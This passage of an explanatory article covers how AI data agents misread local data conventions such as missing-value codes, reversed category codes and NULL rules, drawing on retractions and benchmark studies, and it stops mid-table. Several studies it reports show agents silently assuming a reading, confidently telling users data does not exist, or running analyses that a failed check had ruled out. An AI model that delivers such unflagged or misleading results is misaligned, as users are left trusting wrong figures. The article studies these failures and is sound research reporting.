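# Silent assumptions about local conventions: when AI agents should ask, infer or flag

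## Local conventions and what happens when they are misread

A local convention is a meaning that holds inside one dataset, codebase or organisation but not in general usage. For example, the number 99 can mean "no answer" in one survey file and a person's age in another. A reader cannot tell which from the number alone, and the people who use the file every day may never think to explain it.

Such conventions have become a practical problem for AI agents, which here means language models that carry out tasks in many steps. An agent opens files, writes and runs code, and uses the results to choose its next step, until it has a table, a forecast or a report to deliver. An agent that misreads a convention can still finish the task, with code that runs and a report that reads well but contains a wrong number. Human analysts have long made the same mistake, and their published corrections show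 in some detail how it happens.

### Kinds of convention

Category codes are numbers or letters that stand for groups. In the 2017–2018 round of NHANES, a US national health survey, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention coded men as 1 and women as 2. The choice is arbitrary, and another file may reverse it or use 0 and 1. Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2021), in *Data Smells in Public Datasets*, examined 25 popular datasets on Kaggle, a data-sharing site, and found a heart disease file that coded sex as numbers without documenting which number meant which sex.

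An empty cell is easy to recognise as a missing value, but a marker such as −99 in a column of numbers looks like ordinary data. Researchers call such an entry a disguised missing value. Survey files can use several missing-value markers at once. For a NHANES question about income from wages, the CDC used 1 for yes, 2 for no, 7 for a refusal, 9 for "don't know" and a full stop for a missing entry. The file has 1,856 people under "no", but a program that counts everyone without a "yes" as a "no" gets 2,033, about a tenth too many.

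Some numbers stand for a range. To protect privacy, the CDC recorded every NHANES participant aged 80 or over as 80. In the 2017–2018 file, 427 of the 9,254 people are coded this way. Their average age, weighted to represent the population, is 85, so an analyst who takes the code literally would underestimate it by five years.

Units cause trouble when a column doesn't state its unit or mixes two. Shome and colleagues found measurements without a stated unit in 9 of their 25 datasets, including a breast cancer file with the radius and area of tumours. *Data Engineering for Data Analytics* (Nazabal, Williams and colleagues, 2020) describes London hospital records in which a height column was supposed to be in centimetres, but about 200 patients had their height in metres.

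Labels matter most when they identify the target, the column a model has to learn to predict. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) built a test case from bicycle rental data. The original task was to predict a column called "count". They renamed that column "val_1", added a decoy called "val_2" with the same distribution of values, and changed the instruction to "predict value". Both columns now fit the request, but only "val_1" is the correct target.

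In-house definitions are harder to spot because they use ordinary words. An "active customer" may mean anyone who bought something in the past ninety days at one company and anyone with an open account at another. Researchers meet the same difficulty when they try to repeat each other's work. *The reliability of replications* lists how teams classified survey respondents who described themselves as a "helping family member". The original study had counted them as part-time workers, but some teams placed them outside the labour force, some counted them as full-time, and others divided them by hours worked.

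### Where the meaning lies

The easiest case is when someone has written the convention down, usually in a data dictionary, a document that gives the meaning of each column and code. Survey researchers call it a codebook. Nazabal and colleagues observe that dictionaries are often missing or out of date, and even a current one may not contain the answer. *Analysis of data dictionary formats of HIV clinical trials* covers the dictionaries of 18 studies, four of which gave no data type for any item, so a reader can't be sure whether a number is a quantity or a code. The convention may also be recorded somewhere less obvious. In the replication study, some teams had all the information they needed to recode the variables as the original researchers had, but part of it was only in the original program, and they would have had to read the code closely to find it.

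Other conventions are unwritten but can still be inferred from evidence. Two columns in the London hospital records held scores that cannot fall below zero, yet many entries were −1. Nazabal and colleagues concluded that −1 marked patients who had not had the assessment. Shome and colleagues found two columns of San Francisco building permits that were 90% empty, with the letter Y in every remaining cell. An empty cell there most likely means "no", so an analyst who deletes those rows as incomplete would discard real answers.

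A Turkish survey of stomach medicine use shows how strong such an inference can be. According to *Prevalence and Patterns of Self-Reported Proton Pump Inhibitor Use*, the researchers typed multiple answers as codes separated by full stops, and the spreadsheet software turned eleven of these cells into dates, so that "1.3.4" became 1 March 2004. They reversed the conversion by taking the day, the month and the year minus 2000 as the three codes. They accepted the result only if all three numbers were valid codes, all different and in ascending order, the order that all 138 undamaged multiple-answer cells followed. All eleven cells passed, and the researchers then found that all eleven matched the paper questionnaires.

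There are also conventions that only people know. *Current state and potential of hospitals for automated healthcare-associated infection surveillance* describes a survey of European hospitals in which "unknown" was a possible answer to some questions. The dataset also had "unknown" wherever a hospital had skipped the question. Only the hospitals could tell the two groups apart, because the file doesn't record the difference. The researchers kept "unknown" as a separate category.

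It is not always clear whether a convention is recoverable or known only to people. In the London records, several columns for medical tests contained both zeros and blanks. A zero clearly meant that nobody had done the test. A blank could mean the same, or it could mean that someone forgot to fill in the form. The evidence favored the first reading but did not settle the question. Nazabal and colleagues replaced the blanks with zeros and wrote that they did so based on a belief about what a blank meant.

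### A worked example

Suppose a file lists ten incomes in thousands. Eight are ordinary values that average 40, and the other two are both 99. Someone asks for the mean income.

| Reading of 99 | What the program does | Mean (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| "No answer" | Averages the eight ordinary values | 40 |
| A real income of 99,000 | Averages all ten values | 51.8 |
| "99 or more" | Averages all ten and reports a lower limit | At least 51.8 |

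All three programs run without error because the marker is a number, and each result is a believable income. If the marker had been a question mark, the arithmetic would have failed and the analyst would have looked for the cause.

If a share *s* of the entries carries the marker *m* and the real values average *x*, treating the marker as data shifts the mean by *s* × (*m* − *x*). Here the shift is 0.2 × (99 − 40), or 11.8. If only one entry in fifty were marked, the shift would be about 1.2, and hardly anybody would notice it.

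*Within-Subject Interlaboratory Variability of QuantiFERON-TB Gold In-Tube Tests* describes a case closely resembling the "99 or more" reading. Three laboratories ran a blood test for tuberculosis infection on the same people. In one laboratory, the machine output 9.999 for any optical reading above its working range, and the laboratory's calculation treated 9.999 as an actual measurement. For six people, this produced concentrations of 37.4 to 102.5 units, compared with 8.6 to 18.4 at the other two laboratories.

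Reversing a two-group code changes the sign of the estimated effect but not its size or statistical significance. Let *g* be 0 for untreated patients and 1 for treated ones, and let the outcome be *y* = *a* + *bg*, so that *b* is the effect of treatment. If the file instead uses 1 for untreated patients, its column is *h* = 1 − *g*, and the same relationship becomes *y* = (*a* + *b*) − *bh*. If *h* is misread as *g*, a drug that lowers blood pressure by five points appears to raise it by five.

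### The same mistakes in published research

Deng, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Retraction*, describe such a reversal. They withdrew a study of a gene variant and liver cancer after a reanalysis showed that they had switched the experimental and control groups. The data were sound, but because of the switch the paper had reported the opposite of what they showed.

A codebook does not always protect against this. Verhulst, Hatemi and Martin's *Corrigendum to "The nature of the relationship between personality traits and political attitudes"* (2016) reports an error that came from the codebook itself, which gave the reverse of the attitude items' actual coding. As a result, the researchers wrote "conservatism" where they should have written "liberalism", and vice versa, and they carried the mistake into three later papers. Neither they nor the reviewers suspected an error, because a link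 between conservatism and the trait in question fitted existing theory. Their main conclusion survived because it concerned how much of the link between personality and attitudes was genetic, which depends on the size of the correlation and not on its sign.

A well-known case of a misused category code is a 2015 paper in *Current Biology*, in which Jean Decety and colleagues reported that children from religious households in six countries were less generous. Their file gave each country a number, 1 for the United States, 2 for Canada and so on. They meant to control for country, which requires a separate adjustment for each one. But they entered the country code as a quantity, so their model could only adjust for a difference that rose or fell by the same amount from each code number to the next.

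Shariff, Willard and colleagues (2016), in *What is the association between religious affiliation and children's altruism?*, ran the analysis that the original team had intended. In their model of generosity, the coefficient for religious affiliation was −0.50 without adjustment for country, but shrank to −0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when each country had its own term. Most of the associations with affiliation came from differences between countries, chiefly low generosity in Turkey and South Africa. The original authors retracted the paper in August 2019. In their notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Authors retract paper claiming religious upbringing is linked to less generosity* (2019), they name country of origin as the main predictor of several outcomes, but maintain that the finding in the paper's title, that children from more religious households share less,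 remained significant. Shariff and colleagues also found a small negative link with household religiousness, so at least one of the original conclusions partly survived the correction.

A case closer to the income example concerns missing values. Amelia Karraker and Kenzie Latham studied 2,701 marriages of older Americans and reported that a wife's serious illness raised the risk of divorce, while a husband's did not. Retraction Watch's *To our horror* (2015) prints the faulty line of their program, which recorded a divorce whenever either spouse's value for a certain variable was not zero. The statistics package Stata writes a missing value as a full stop and treats it as different from zero, so the program counted couples who had left the study as divorced. The corrected line also requires that neither value be missing.

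Correcting the error changed the results substantially, according to Retraction Watch's *Divorce study felled by a coding error gets a second chance* (2015). The share of marriages ending in divorce fell from 32% to 6%, and the share lost from the study rose from under 1% to 35%. The difference between husbands and wives disappeared across all the illnesses combined, and there was still evidence of it only for heart problems. The error came to light because two other researchers, I-Fen Lin and Susan Brown, had estimated a divorce rate of about 5% from the same survey and wrote to ask why the published figure was so much higher.

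Groenewegen, Boerma and colleagues (2022), in *Task shifting from general practitioners to practice assistants and nurses*, retracted a 34-country survey over a similar error. Some doctors had answered "not applicable" because they had no nurse in their practice. The program recoded these answers as "yes", although the method section described them as recoded to "no". The paper went through checks by the co-authors, an internal review at their institute and the journal's peer review before a reader noticed that a figure disagreed with the supplementary tables. Mismatched numbers also exposed the error in the divorce study.

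Nobody has a good estimate of how common such errors are. Kovacs, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the black box of article retractions*, surveyed authors whose papers had been retracted over problems with data management. Of 85 usable answers about the type of error, 12 named data coding, but fewer than 5% of the people they reached had responded. *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* found problems with preparing or analysing data in 248 of 884 retraction notices, but that category is much wider than misread conventions. Both counts leave out undetected errors. Gilbert Gee, the editor who handled the divorce paper, suspected that the known cases were a small share of the total, and pointed to large surveys with incomplete codebooks and unclear or duplicate variables.

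### What an agent can do

An agent given the ten incomes faces an underspecified task, because the request and the data allow more than one reading and the choice between them changes the result. Stoisser and colleagues formalize this. Let *o* be everything the agent observes, including the prompt and the data, and let *C*(*o*) be the set of ways to frame the task that *o* allows. If the set has one member, the agent should proceed. If it has several, the task is ambiguous. They apply this to the choice of target column and measure of success, but it also applies to the meaning of a code. They kept an ambiguous task only if the choice would matter to a competent solver. The meaning of 99 would not matter, for example, if the user wanted the number of rows in the income file.

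The agent can handle the two entries in four ways. It can ask the user what they mean. It can infer a reading from available evidence, such as a codebook or the appearance of 99 in another column where no real value could be that high. It can flag its reading and go ahead, for instance by reporting a mean of 40 and adding that it left out two entries of 99 as "no answer" and that the mean would be 51.8 if they were real incomes. Or it can make a silent assumption, which means acting on a reading without mentioning it in what it delivers. Each option has drawbacks, and some work well together, since an agent can infer a reading and also flag it.

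An agent can ask the user questions only if its harness allows it. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages the text it receives and controls whether it can reach the user. An agent that can't ask can still flag its assumptions in whatever it delivers.

The harness can also keep a trace, which records the agent's reasoning, code and tool calls. An agent may write in its trace that 99 probably means "missing", drop the two entries, and deliver a report that doesn't mention them. This is still a silent assumption, because a user who has only the report cannot know that the agent made a choice they might question.

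Stoisser and colleagues use the term *unflagged misframing* for the resulting failure, in which an agent produces coherent work that solves a plausible but unintended task. In tests published in May 2026, they gave tasks with two candidate target columns to agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. Depending on the model, the agents chose the wrong column on 39% to 63% of the tasks. The error rate alone doesn't count much against the agents, because the researchers had designed the decoys so that the data gave almost no hint of which column was right, and guessing at random would do about as well. But the agents could have pointed out the ambiguity in what they submitted, and they didn't do so in any of the wrong submissions.

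## Finding the conventions a task depends on

An agent can't ask about a code, infer its meaning or flag it until it notices that the code needs interpreting. It therefore starts by listing everything in the data and the request that can change the result. It then examines the actual values and marks which meanings are documented.

### Making the inventory

*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a critical cell as one that contains an error and can affect the answer, for instance because the calculation filters on it or adds it up. An agent doesn't know at the start which cells contain errors, but it can work out from the request which cells can affect the answer, and look for errors there.

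Suppose a manager asks for last year's average order value among active customers in the north. The result depends on the column of amounts, but also on the columns that decide which rows to include. Those are easy to overlook because their values never appear in the answer. The result also depends on the term "active customer", which may not match any column. For an invented file, the inventory might look like this:

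| Item | What the values show | Documented? |
|---|---|---|
| Order amount | Mostly 10 to 400, with some negative values and a cluster at exactly 0 | No |
| Region | Codes 1 to 5, and 9 | 1 to 5 only |
| Order date | Hundreds of orders on 1 January 1900 | Format only |
| "Active customer" | No such column, but a status column contains A, D and P | No |

The gaps in the last column are the meanings the agent still has to infer, ask about or flag. A partly documented column needs particular care, because a dictionary entry for region codes 1 to 5 can make the whole column seem explained. An undocumented code 9 might mean "unknown", "abroad" or something else.

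### Profiling the values

Data profiling means summarising what a column contains, such as its smallest and largest values, the number of empty cells and how often each value occurs. An agent should look for impossible values, such as a negative age, codes that the dictionary doesn't list, and spikes, which are values far more common than their neighbours. Spikes often fall on repeated-digit numbers such as 999 or on default dates. They can also appear because values were grouped, as in NHANES, which records its oldest participants as age 80.

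Software can do part of this search. *Expanding tidy data principles to facilitate missing data exploration* (2018) describes a function that takes a list of common markers for missing data, such as "N/A", "MISSING" and −99, and counts each one in every column. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025), a survey of data-quality tools, describes checks that accept users' own placeholders, and others that count how many different markers a table uses.

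To know which codes or labels a column uses, an agent needs the complete list of its distinct values. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's database queries before they run. If the agent filters for "United States" and a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", the system rejects the query and returns those values. If the agent has seen only a preview, the system lets the query through, because a few sample rows cannot prove that a value is absent.

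In *SilentProbe* (2026), agents without such a list queried online services that returned zero rows and no error message when given an unrecognised label. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with zero rows. The agents tried another value in only 11 of the 94, and none of those attempts found any data. One agent went from "information security" to "security" and then to "cybersecurity", but the service used none of these terms. Most of the final answers were cautiously worded, but in 28% of the failures the agent told the user without qualification that something did not exist when it did.

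### Disguised missing values

*A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) formally defines 35 types of error. One is the disguised missing value, an entry that the column's rules allow but that stands in for a missing value. For example, a new employee had not provided a tax number and the database did not accept an empty cell, so the record contained 12 345 678 901. Rules against empty cells are a common cause, but people also enter false values to protect their privacy or leave a default value in place.

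Under this definition, −99 in a column that allows only ages from 0 to 120 is a range violation instead. Nazabal and colleagues use "disguised missing value" more broadly and include −99. The distinction matters for detection because a simple range check on an age column finds −99 but not 99.

Detecting a placeholder inside the permitted range requires other evidence. In *FAHES*, Qahtan, Elmagarmid and colleagues give the examples of "11111111" as a phone number and "Some college" as a level of education. The repeated digits make the phone number suspicious, but the education level looks like any other answer. Bhadauria and colleagues warn that a placeholder can be impossible to detect if it occurs only once or a few times and fits the rest of the column.

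An early statistical method shows the limits of searching for known markers. Ceritli, Williams and Geddes (2020), in *ptype*, wrote a program that infers whether a column contains integers, dates, text or another type of data, and which entries are missing or anomalous. For each type, a small model gives the probability of any string of characters. The model for missing entries is a list of codes that includes −1, −9, −99, NA and NULL. Once the program has settled on a column type *k*, it calculates the probability that an entry *x* is missing:

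P(missing | *k*, *x*) = π<sub>m</sub> p(*x* | missing) / [π<sub>k</sub> p(*x* | *k*) + π<sub>m</sub> p(*x* | missing) + π<sub>a</sub> p(*x* | anomalous)]

The π terms are fixed weights that favour ordinary entries. The integer model spreads its probability over all integers, so it gives −99 very little. The missing-value model covers a short list and gives −99 much more, so the program labels the entry as missing. That label was correct for one column in a rodent dataset. But the formula uses only the column's type, so −1 gets the same probability of being missing in a column of winter temperatures as in a column of ages. Ceritli and colleagues acknowledged that this causes false alarms and planned to develop a separate missing-value model for each data type. That alone would not separate temperatures from ages, since both are integers.

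On 43 test datasets, ptype correctly flagged 0.34% of all entries as missing or anomalous and wrongly flagged 1.13%, so about three flags in four were false. Some of the false flags had causes other than number codes. For example, ptype's model for text did not include apostrophes, so it flagged "Alzheimer's disease".

To tell temperatures from ages, a program needs to know what the column measures. *Cocoon* (2024) describes a tool that combines column statistics with a language model's interpretation of the column. In one example, the model classified a frequent date as a default placeholder. In another, every US social security number in a column wrongly began with 999. The statistical check reported no errors because the pattern was consistent, so the tool also prompts the model to describe the values a column should contain, given its meaning.

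The meaning of 999 also depends on context. In *Data Smells*, Foidl, Felderer and Ramler (2022) describe it as probably an emergency number in a telephone directory but possibly a missing entry in a column of ages. They warn that checks designed to work without context raise many alerts, each of which someone has to examine. When they scanned 246 public datasets for a wide range of oddities, such as ambiguous dates and numbers stored as text, 120 of the datasets had three to five suspicious columns and 45 had more than ten. An agent can reduce this work by examining only the columns in its inventory.

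### Why a code can do more harm than an empty cell

As Shome and colleagues explain, analysis tools have built-in checks for empty values and typically leave those values out of their statistics. An undocumented −9999 passes those checks, so the program includes it in every average, filter and model, and a summary of the file may show the column as complete. Leaving out empty cells can also bias a result, for example if people with high incomes are less likely to answer, but the analyst can at least see how many answers are missing.

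Agents also have trouble with other faults that produce no error message. *AgentCheck* (2026) reports tests of five agents on faulty tool responses. All five did worst when the response was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty but carried no error code. The strongest agent overall, which used DeepSeek, passed 29 of 40 such tests, and one using Llama passed 13. In one test, the researchers asked for India's current population and supplied a 2011 census figure. Three agents presented it as current, while the other two read the year in the response and gave the latest figure.

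### How models cope with flawed tables

*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models answer questions when a table contains flaws. Experts chose 53 tasks based on 27 real tables and cleaned the data. They then wrote 260 small programs that each insert one kind of flaw into at most 10% of the rows. The flaws are empty cells, bad values such as −1, 9999 or "TEST", implausible extremes, mixed formats, and contradictions such as a journey that ends before it starts. The researchers varied the size of the tables to produce 2,980 test cases. Each has one correct answer, calculated from a repaired copy of the table.

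They compared nine models on a subset of 313 cases. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers when the models could run code.

| Model | Clean | Bad values | Empty cells | Extremes | Mixed formats | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 54.7 | 50.9 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 41.5 | 37.7 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.2 | 41.5 | 35.8 | 31.2 | 54.7 | 25.0 |
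| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 88.7 | 35.8 | 41.5 | 56.2 | 47.2 | 35.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 54.7 | 73.6 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9 | 26.4 | 28.3 | 27.1 | 54.7 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 47.2 | 39.6 | 64.6 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini | 75.5 | 43.4 | 43.4 | 33.3 | 79.2 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.5 | 9.4 | 20.8 | 8.3 | 15.1 | 14.3 |

All of these models now have successors. The bad-values column is closest to the problem of undocumented codes, and no model got more than 55% of those cases right. Bad values were not consistently harder than empty cells: four models did better on them, four did worse and one scored the same. This doesn't show that codes and empty cells are equally dangerous in ordinary work, because many of the inserted placeholders were conspicuous and the prompt told the models to watch for all five kinds of flaw.

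A model can get a RADAR question wrong because it missed the flaw in the data or because it repaired the flaw badly. With code, o4-mini got 67.6% right when the correct repair was to delete a row, but 44.8% when it had to work out the value from other cells. Gu and colleagues also saw models apply generic routines, such as deleting incomplete rows, without identifying the actual problem.

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested finding flaws in data separately from repairing them. They gave Qwen Plus, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5 Mini 154 RADAR cases in three versions: the original table, a table with every relevant error marked, and a table with the errors already repaired. Marking the errors made little difference. When using code, the models scored 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points higher on the repaired tables than on the marked ones, so showing them where the errors were was not enough for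 them to handle the errors correctly.

The models also had trouble finding the flaws. When they read the table without code, they found every relevant flawed row in 44% to 61% of cases if those rows were near the top, and in 59% to 73% if they were near the bottom. The gap was smaller when they used code, but it remained. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a model inspect five shuffled copies of each table, pooled the suspected errors, and gave an agent detailed instructions for checking and repairing them. This raised accuracy by 3.8 to 18.5 points across five models, but required five extra model calls.

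### DiscRun-Bench

RADAR scores only the final answer, so a model gets no credit for telling the user about a problem. Chen and Arifuzzaman score disclosure separately in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*. Their 2026 benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, has ten families of data-preparation tasks, with 33 variants in total, on subjects such as river flow, business loans and food inspections. The data in each family contain hazards, such as mixed units, incomplete coverage or conflicting sources. One family uses a file that lists all the companies in the S&P 500 share index in a single cell for each date. A program that reads only the first name in each cell would produce a normal-looking table that follows one company.

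All variants in a family have the same data and hazards. One gives the task without hints, while others direct the agent to a particular hazard or tell it how to respond to problems. Comparing them shows whether an agent can discover a hazard by itself or can only handle one named in the prompt. A program checks the data against known correct values, and keyword patterns check whether the written answer mentions the hazards.

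The prompt and documentation vary across three levels. At the first, the agent gets only the raw files and a general request to clean and prepare them. At the second, it gets a prompt written for the task. At the third, it gets the same prompt plus documentation, including format descriptions and code dictionaries. Not every variant runs at every level.

In Chen and Arifuzzaman's tests, the pass rates at the second level on the 23 variants with hints were 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 9% for GPT-4o-mini and 0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The last two models mostly failed to submit a valid answer, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they handle conventions. Sonnet missed none of 19 unit-conversion hazards and Haiku missed one. But when the documentation described a different format from the one in the file, Sonnet missed the mismatch in 18 of 19 cases and Haiku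 in all 18.

More documentation did not always help. Sonnet's pass rate on the hinted variants fell from 70% to 57% at the third level, while Haiku's stayed the same. Sonnet's fall was only three variants out of 23, with one run of each, so it could easily be chance. In a task without hints that combined several sources, Sonnet ran out of steps after receiving the extra documents and never made a valid submission. GPT-4o-mini repeated terms from the documentation in one explanation, but its code did not follow the policy they described.

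### The plan-run-verify-resolve routine

Chen and Arifuzzaman then tested whether a more structured routine would make Haiku report more hazards. In the planning stage, a model reads the task and writes down the goals, the likely input files and the topics the answer should cover. The ordinary agent then does the work, treating the plan as advice it can override if the data contradict it. In the verification stage, a model reviews the answer and a fixed program checks its format. If either finds a problem, the last stage sends corrections back to the agent or refers the task to a person.

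The researchers compared this routine with the ordinary agent on 39 combinations of task and prompt level, running each three times. Haiku's rate of reporting the relevant hazards rose from 0.738 to 0.898, higher than Sonnet's 0.852 without the routine. For hazards the prompt had not named, Haiku's rate rose from 0.571 to 0.739.

Chen and Arifuzzaman broke down the 0.181 rise in the overall task score. Planning raised the score by 0.103, more tolerant handling of submissions by 0.087, and retries after verification by only 0.011. Tasks on which the new routine did worse lowered it by 0.019. In 22 of 147 ordinary runs, the software had rejected an otherwise acceptable answer because Haiku had wrapped it in an extra layer of formatting, and the new routine could read such answers.

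This breakdown applies to the task score, not the rate of reporting hazards. Chen and Arifuzzaman could not recalculate that rate from their stored outputs for the ordinary agent with the formatting problem fixed. The correction could be large. If 15% of the ordinary runs were counted as reporting nothing because of their format, but had actually reported hazards as often as the others, the ordinary agent's true rate would be 0.738 / 0.85, or about 0.87, and the routine would have added only about 0.03. This assumption is pessimistic, but the published figures do not rule it out.

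Keyword scoring adds to the uncertainty because an agent can use an expected word without understanding the problem, or describe the problem in words that the patterns don't cover. The rate also counts only the real hazards the agent mentioned, so unnecessary warnings don't lower it. The routine's prompts shared some vocabulary with a few task families, but the gain stayed between 0.125 and 0.165 without those families. Three runs per combination support an average over the whole set but are too few to show much about any single task.

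### How much prompting can explain

Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silent failure is largely a matter of elicitation, meaning the model could have raised the hazard but its routine did not prompt it to. The best evidence is the higher rate for unnamed hazards, since the planning stage had no special information about the datasets. The formatting problem makes the size of that effect uncertain. The effect also appeared only with Haiku, as neither GPT-4o-mini nor Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite improved with the routine.

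The uneven misses suggest that models sometimes fail to notice hazards, as well as failing to report them. The Claude models almost always reported unit problems without the routine, so they did not generally keep quiet about hazards. But they almost never reported a mismatch between a file and its documentation, which an agent can find only by comparing the two. Prompting also has limits, since the models in RADAR performed poorly even though the prompt listed the kinds of flaw to expect. However, RADAR measured whether answers were correct, so it can't show whether those models would have mentioned the flaws if asked.

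Even an agent that finds a problem may not act on it. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on 97 tasks in industrial quality analysis. Many steps in these tasks depend on an earlier check. For example, an analyst should not study variation between parts if too much of the measured variation comes from the measuring instrument. At matched points in the work, the agents were right 92% of the time when the data allowed them to continue, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. In 174 of the errors, the agent calculated the check correctly and then ran the analysis that the check had ruled out.

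Telling the agents they could stop helped some of them, but 12 of the 13 still made the right choice less than half the time when a check had failed. The remaining agent improved from 23% to 79%, but its rate of correctly continuing fell from 82% to 67%. These scores count any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent's report dismisses the result. Experts who reviewed a sample of reports from 11 of the agents estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of such cases (interval 31% to 61%).

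Automatic checks can catch some mistakes without relying on the model to flag them. Yan and colleagues compared their system with an earlier agent, DS-STAR, on 1,054 tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for both. Their system gave 289 plausible but wrong answers, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. Among delivered answers, errors in transforming the data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, while errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can detect a merge with no matching condition, but it usually has no rule for deciding which rows the user meant.

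## Working out a convention from documents, code and data

An agent can often fill the gaps in its inventory without asking the user. It should try, because asking about something already written in the project folder wastes the user's time. Inference is justified when the evidence rules out every other reading that would change the result. The agent is still guessing if the evidence only makes one reading more likely than the rest.

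### What users leave unsaid

People who ask for an analysis leave out what they expect a sensible analyst to fill in. Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, sort requests about tables by whether a system can fill these gaps alone. Near-universal conventions fill some gaps. For example, "highest mountain" means the highest in the world. Other gaps are choices the user leaves open, where any reasonable option would do; someone who asks how two columns are related may not mind which measure of correlation the analyst picks. Gomm and colleagues call both kinds of request cooperative. "What is the average temperature?" is uncooperative, because it names no place and no convention supplies one.

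They applied this scheme to 15 sets of table questions, using GPT-5 to classify up to 500 questions from each. Only a small fraction had a single interpretation, especially in sets that involve complex analysis. Often the calculation was clear but the question did not specify which data it should cover. These results don't measure how often an agent needs to ask, because the classifier judged each question without seeing any tables. An agent that already has the right file can resolve many of these ambiguities by opening it.

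A local code needs different treatment from both kinds of cooperative request because no universal convention covers it and the user has not left its meaning to the agent's discretion. Region code 9 in the order file from the previous section has a correct meaning, and the agent needs evidence from the project to find it.

### Ranking the evidence

An explicit definition, such as the data dictionary entry "9 = delivered abroad", is normally the best evidence, because someone wrote it to explain what the code means. It can still be out of date or wrong from the start, as in the study of personality and politics whose codebook had the attitude items reversed. The agent should check the definition against the data. If the orders coded 9 have domestic postcodes, "delivered abroad" is doubtful.

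The agent can next check the program that wrote the file, which shows how each value got there. If the order form stores a 9 whenever a customer skips the region field, then 9 means "not given" in those rows, even if the dictionary defines it differently. The team may have changed the program since, so the agent has to find the version that was in use when the data was recorded. A program that only reads the file is weaker evidence, because it shows how one colleague interpreted the values, including any mistakes they made. For example, an agent that relied on the program used to analyze the retracted survey of doctors would have read "not applicable" as "yes".

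Without a definition or a program, the agent can test a reading against the rest of the data. Questionnaires often have skip patterns, which send some people past a question. If only people with a job see the question about working hours, a blank from anyone else means "not asked". Totals help too. If the company's published sales exceed the sum of regions 1 to 5 by exactly the value of the orders coded 9, the company evidently counts those orders as sales, but the total doesn't show whether 9 means "abroad" or "unknown". A pattern can also be consistently wrong, like the column of social security numbers that all began with 999. A check is most useful when a wrong reading would probably fail it, as with the Turkish researchers' rules for recovering answers from dates.

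Common practice in a field narrows the options but seldom leaves only one. Many surveys reserve 9 for some kind of missing answer, but that could be a refusal, a "don't know" or a skipped question. Experts also define the same word differently. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give the example of "protest" in two classifications of political events. The Crowd Counting Consortium counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while CAMEO does not.

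The weakest evidence is what the model would guess from the column name and the value alone. This guess helps in listing possible readings but not in choosing between them, because it would be the same for any file with a similar column. The model can also follow its guess instead of a written definition, which is a large part of what makes the DABstep benchmark difficult.

### The NULL rule in DABstep

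*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) has 450 questions drawn from the work of analysts at Adyen, a payments company. An agent receives a file of more than 100,000 payments, a table of fee rules and several documents, including a manual. The 72 easy questions mostly need one data source, while the 378 hard ones typically require combining several sources and applying rules from the manual.

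NULL is a database's marker for an empty cell, and it usually means that the value is unknown or missing. In DABstep's fee table, a NULL means that the rule applies to every value of that column. The manual states this outright. An invented table with three rules shows what happens to an agent that overlooks it:

| Rule | Credit payment? | Fee on a €50 payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | €0.40 |
| B | No | €0.20 |
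| C | NULL | €0.25 |

Suppose someone asks for the average fee on a €50 credit payment. The obvious query keeps the rows where "credit payment" equals "yes". This leaves out rule C, which has NULL in that column, because in SQL, the usual language for database queries, comparing NULL with anything gives neither true nor false. The query runs without a warning and returns a believable fee of €0.40. But rule C covers all payments, including credit payments, so the correct answer is the average of rules A and C, which is €0.325.

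The error can be much smaller in the real data. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) works through a question about the average fee that the card scheme NexPay would charge for a €50 credit transaction. The correct answer is 0.352294, but dropping the NULL rows gives 0.353053. The difference is about 0.2%, too small to notice by checking whether the figure looks reasonable.

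Some columns in the fee table hold lists, such as the merchant categories a rule covers. These cells are never NULL. An empty list means "every value" instead, which the manual doesn't explain. An agent can still infer this, because a rule with an empty list of merchant categories would otherwise apply to no merchant, and the manual has already established that a rule can leave a field open. When Ye reversed this one reading, the answers changed on 87 of the 97 questions that involved matching payments to fee rules.

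### Does the documentation help, or the way the agent gets it?

Companies that sell documentation systems for data agents report large gains, but such a system usually combines written definitions with special search tools and instructions. In September 2026, Ye separated these by running four models on DABstep under four conditions:

- **Database only.** The agent could see the tables and column names but had no documentation.
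- **Empty lookup.** The agent had tools for looking up definitions and an instruction to use them before writing a query, but the descriptions were blank.
- **Manual in the prompt.** The agent had the same basic tools as in the database-only condition, plus the full text of the manual, about 22,000 characters.
- **Full lookup.** The agent had the lookup tools and a structured file of definitions, which Ye had written from the benchmark's documents before running any tests.

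The table shows the percentage of hard questions that each model answered correctly.

| Condition | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
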